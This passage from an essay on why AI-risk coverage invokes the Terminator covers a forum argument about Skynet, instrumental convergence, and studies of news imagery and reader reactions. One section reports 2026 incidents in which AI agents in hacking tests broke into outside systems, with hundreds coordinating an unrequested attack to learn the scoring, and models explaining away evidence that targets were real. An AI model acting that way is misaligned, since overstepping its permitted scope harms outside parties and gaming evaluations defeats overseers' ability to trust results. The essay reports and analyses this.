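The fullest defence of the comparison came out a year before the statement. In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, skluug, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI risk is a regular subject, that people worried about AI should stop denying the resemblance. The writer claimed "zero relevant expertise", but the argument doesn't depend on any. It has two premises:

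- People may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves.
- That AI may not share their goals.

According to skluug, these premises explain both why rogue AI makes a plausible story and why it might be a real danger. Someone who asks whether AI risk is like the Terminator wants to know whether machines might wipe out humanity, not whether time travel is involved, and a person who believes this could happen ought to say yes.

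The post criticizes others who worry about AI risk. The journalist Kelsey Piper had said in 2021 that AI risk didn't look much like the film, in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, had complained about journalists who put a Terminator on every article and had denied that anyone expected machines to turn spiteful for no reason. But skluug replied that Skynet isn't spiteful, because in both films it attacks people only to protect itself. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that staying switched on and removing obstacles will usually help a system whatever its final goal is.

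In the post, skluug concedes that the cyborg assassin is absurd and that the films make the war too even, because a real superintelligence would leave people little chance. On that point, AI risk would be "worse than Terminator". Skluug also accepts that some researchers expect a different kind of catastrophe. A Vox article had contrasted the films with a "creepier" scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems gain influence. The Vox writer took this to mean influence over people's opinions. Christiano replied that he had meant control of resources, with control of the military as a central example, and that this part of his scenario really was more like *Terminator*. A commenter on skluug's post, apparently the Vox writer, admitted to not having seen the film in a while.

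Skluug suspected that advocates rejected the comparison more out of embarrassment than out of concern for accuracy. People think the film is silly, and advocates don't want to seem silly. In the post, Skluug called the denials dishonest and short-sighted. An advocate who rejects the comparison and then describes machines exterminating humanity will leave listeners wondering whether they have misunderstood. Rejecting it also wastes an opportunity, since films about comets and asteroids helped win support for work on asteroid defence.

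The argument works for Skynet, and it answers the charge that the films are about hatred. Skynet is a recognisable version of the loss-of-control half of CAIS's list, but not of the other half. skluug also doesn't deal with consciousness, though in the second film Skynet becomes "self aware" just before the war. The argument does little to defend the pictures. A still of a red-eyed metal skull shows the robot, which skluug set aside as beside the point, and it looks full of hate whatever the motive in the script. Piper was therefore wrong about the plot, but she fairly described the impression a reader gets from the picture.

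### The break-ins of 2026

In 2023 both sides were arguing about systems that did not yet exist. By 2026 some AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had acted in ways their makers had not approved.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident that July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the main motive was to learn how the test was scored. In September Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which its own models had broken into outside systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration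 mistake had left them connected. Anthropic blamed recklessness and a habit of explaining away evidence that the targets were real, and found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

None of these agents had a body, which supports the complaint about robots, though Anthropic's own diagram draws the model as a small boxy robot. Neither investigation found that the agents hated people. They were trying to do well on a test, and in the Hugging Face case they targeted the scoring when many of their tasks proved impossible. This looks like proxy gaming, and a little like Skynet in the first film, which takes a job it was given much too far.

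The incidents count more against the claim that takeover is only a film plot. Hundreds of AI systems coordinated an attack that nobody had asked for, so it is no longer enough to say that such systems do what people program them to do. Cohn's doubts about complex plans also look weaker now, because the agents divided up the work among themselves over several days.

This was still far from a takeover. The agents did pursue a course of their own, but neither METR nor Anthropic reported that people had tried to stop them and failed. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack on its own once it identified the target as real, although in most reruns it continued.

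## Why do such pictures persist, and what do they do to readers?

Software is hard to photograph. A newspaper can illustrate a story about a chatbot with a face, a screenshot or a company logo. If none of those will do, it needs a visual metaphor, which in AI coverage has often been a robot.

In the Reuters Institute interview *What's wrong with the robots?*, Maggie Mustaklem, a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, said such pictures persist because most journalists presumably use stock photographs, and the stock libraries offer little besides blue brains, cyborgs and robots touching screens of blue code. She thought the pictures looked much as they had 10 or even 25 years earlier, although the technology had changed rapidly. Her interviewer, Marina Adami, admitted using such images in her own articles.

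Reporters seldom choose the pictures. Mustaklem described visual work as "quite a separate department in newsrooms", and said it would be very unusual for a journalist to have a say in the final photograph. Stuart Russell made reporters promise to keep the Terminator off their articles, but they may not have had the power to do so.

AI Myths found R2-D2, the small robot from *Star Wars*, on an article about AI for small and medium-sized businesses. It describes such mismatches as harmless in themselves and often hilarious. An angry robot on an article about extinction is more likely to mislead, because readers have some reason to take the picture literally.

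### Image generators and other alternatives

Newspapers can now generate pictures instead of buying them, but at least one early tool produced the same kind of imagery. *Generative AI models generate AI hype* describes a test of Stable Diffusion with four prompts, which were "artificial intelligence", the same words with "in healthcare" or "in science" added, and a request for a news article's cover image. The testers made 20 pictures for each prompt. Whatever the prompt, over 90% of the pictures contained humanoids. Only one of the 20 healthcare pictures, and one of the 20 science pictures, had anything to do with the field named.

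On the image bank Shutterstock, 11 of the first 20 results for "artificial intelligence" contained a humanoid or a robot, so the generator produced such images more often than the library it might replace. The testers suspected that the training data was the cause. Generators are trained partly on stock photographs and sometimes reproduce their watermarks.

Eighty pictures from one early model are weak evidence about image generators in 2026. But Adami got a similar result when she asked ChatGPT for an image of recent developments in AI, and it produced a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens. The testers also found a partial fix, suggesting that users describe a scene, such as a doctor looking at a medical scan on a computer, instead of a concept.

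Mustaklem gave newsrooms similar advice. She suggested asking what kind of AI the article is about and where people use it, then having the writer supply keywords for the picture search. Better Images of AI also commissions artists to make alternatives that anyone can reuse. Mustaklem admired the work, but none of its pictures suited a healthcare client of hers. The interview includes two of these pictures. One is a collage of mirrors reflecting a variety of people, which represents the human origin of AI's data, though few readers would guess that without the caption.

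All this advice works best for AI that already exists. A photographer can show AI in use at a hospital but can't photograph human extinction, and a system that secretly gathers power would look like any other computer. That is probably one reason most outlets fell back on photos of Sam Altman in May 2023. A still from a film gives editors another option, a ready-made picture of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

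Stock libraries therefore explain the generic robots better than they explain the Terminator. An editor who searches for "artificial intelligence" will find white humanoids without asking for them, but has to think of the film before printing a chrome skull. Writers still have the films in mind. The Daily Star wrote of "Terminator-style AI" in January 2026, and a Vice piece in 2025 argued that the film had got the AI takeover wrong. These two written references, from opposite sides of the argument, can't show whether such references are becoming more common or whether the press still uses images from the films.

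### How common are the robots?

Robot pictures may be rarer than their critics suggest. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 pictures from articles about AI in six German national newspapers and magazines. They compared 2019 with the twelve months from November 2022, a period that includes the CAIS statement's publication. People were the most common subject in both periods, at 44% and 45% of everything pictured, and were usually the main figures in the article. The share of robots fell from 16% to 7%.

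The number of robot pictures still rose, from about 35 to 67, because the papers ran many more AI articles in the second period. A regular reader could easily have seen more robots than before. Nearly all of the 67 pictures showed humanoid robots. Only 8% of the illustrated articles on generative AI, which produces text or images, had a robot picture.

Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT had changed what journalists imagined when they thought of AI, from a humanlike robot to an ordinary computer program. ChatGPT may also simply have given picture editors a screen to show. The result covers only serious German papers. The researchers also looked at tabloids but found too few illustrated articles about AI to include them. They give no separate figure for Terminators.

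Other counts are less reassuring. In *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) used software to sort pictures from AITopics, a website that collects AI news. Robots were the most common type of picture, and they became more common between 2015 and 2019. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues summarise an earlier comparison of two newspapers, in which people appeared in 72% of the New York Times's pictures and 85% of China Daily's. When either paper showed the AI itself, it typically used a humanoid robot. These results don't necessarily conflict with the German ones, since robots could have become more common up to 2019 and less common once ChatGPT arrived.

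*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed the wording of 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the Daily Mail, the Sun and the Mirror. The articles came from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Language about danger appeared in 37.7% of the earlier articles and 44.8% of the later ones, and the share of wording about warnings tripled.

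Two people then read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. The share that presented AI as a very broad or unspecified threat roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. More specific worries, such as fraud, also grew. The collection stopped on 31 May 2023, the day after CAIS published its statement, so the statement can account for very little of this growth, and the press was already warning about AI when it appeared.

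Ryazanov and colleagues collected no pictures, so their figures can't show whether pictures of robots became more common as the warnings did. There is some reason to suspect they did, since a vague threat leaves picture editors with nothing specific to show. But sentences that gave AI a humanlike role, such as thinking or speaking, fell from 3.22% to 2.33% of the total, so the press evidently could become more alarmed about AI without describing it as humanlike more often.

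Extinction was also a fairly minor theme over a longer period. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract the harms mentioned in 42,853 English-language articles, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Harms to society ranked first of six categories, and existential risk ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental risk.

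### What alarming headlines do

Critics of the statement worried that talk of extinction would distract people from harms AI was already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential risk, immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

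The extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms. The only sign of a drop came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. That difference was on the edge of significance after correction and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The paper's title states the finding a little more firmly, but the results do count against the idea that readers can only worry about one thing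 at a time. Participants also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Institutions may behave differently from readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A newspaper can lead with only one story, even if its readers can worry about several risks at once. The experiments also used sober headlines without pictures, so they are a fair test of "Risk of Extinction" in the New York Times but not of "TERMINATOR killers" in the Daily Express.

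Research on wording suggests that an article's subject matters more than its style. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave American volunteers articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read versions with humanlike wording, in which nobody fully understands how the models "think", while others read versions that referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Another group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The final sample of 815 participants answered questions before and after reading.

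The humanlike wording made little difference. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. But the catastrophe articles made readers less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. These readers also described AI in more humanlike terms in a short writing task afterwards, which suggests that frightening content can encourage people to think of AI as a character even without robot imagery.

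That group had only 97 people, and Hou and colleagues compared the group's answers with its earlier ones. The questions about safety testing were different the second time, so some of the apparent loss of confidence may come from that change. The result was inconclusive for the fear closest to Skynet, that people might lose control of AI. A single session also can't measure a gradual effect from years of reading about machines that think, so such an effect remains possible.

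### What films and pictures do

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied the influence of films in a survey experiment published in 2018. They described it for the website Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers. They also asked which science-fiction films people had seen. Half the sample got these questions first, to remind them of the films, and half got them last.

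Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition among those who had seen the most. The link with viewing is hard to interpret because people who already distrust machines may choose to watch more science fiction. The effect of the reminder is better evidence. It suggests that mentioning the Terminator mainly affects people who already know the films well, and that most opposition to autonomous weapons has other causes.

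One experiment did vary the picture. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both and some neither. Independently of the text, participants saw one of four things:

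- no picture
- an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Siri, Apple's voice assistant
- two friendly personal robots
- a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron, the villainous robot of an *Avengers* film

The researchers then measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding it and banning it. The pictures made no significant difference by themselves, but their effect depended on the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the warning about the end of humanity, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants with the optimistic text.

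The two groups read different texts as well as seeing different pictures, so that gap of about half a point can't be attributed to the Terminator alone. The interaction between picture and text explained only about 1% of the variation in people's answers. Bingaman and colleagues suggested that people who knew little about AI could not tell what a picture meant until the text conveyed the same message. If so, a Terminator picture probably has very little effect on readers of an article about insurance, but might have slightly more under a headline about extinction.

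The experiment took place before ChatGPT, and participants saw the pictures once. The film group saw both Ultron and the Terminator, so the effects of the two can't be separated. More importantly, the experiment asked about support for AI, whereas the researchers complain that Terminator pictures give people the wrong idea of the danger. Testing that would mean asking readers how they think AI might cause a disaster, and whether it would need a body to do it. No experiment is known to have done so.
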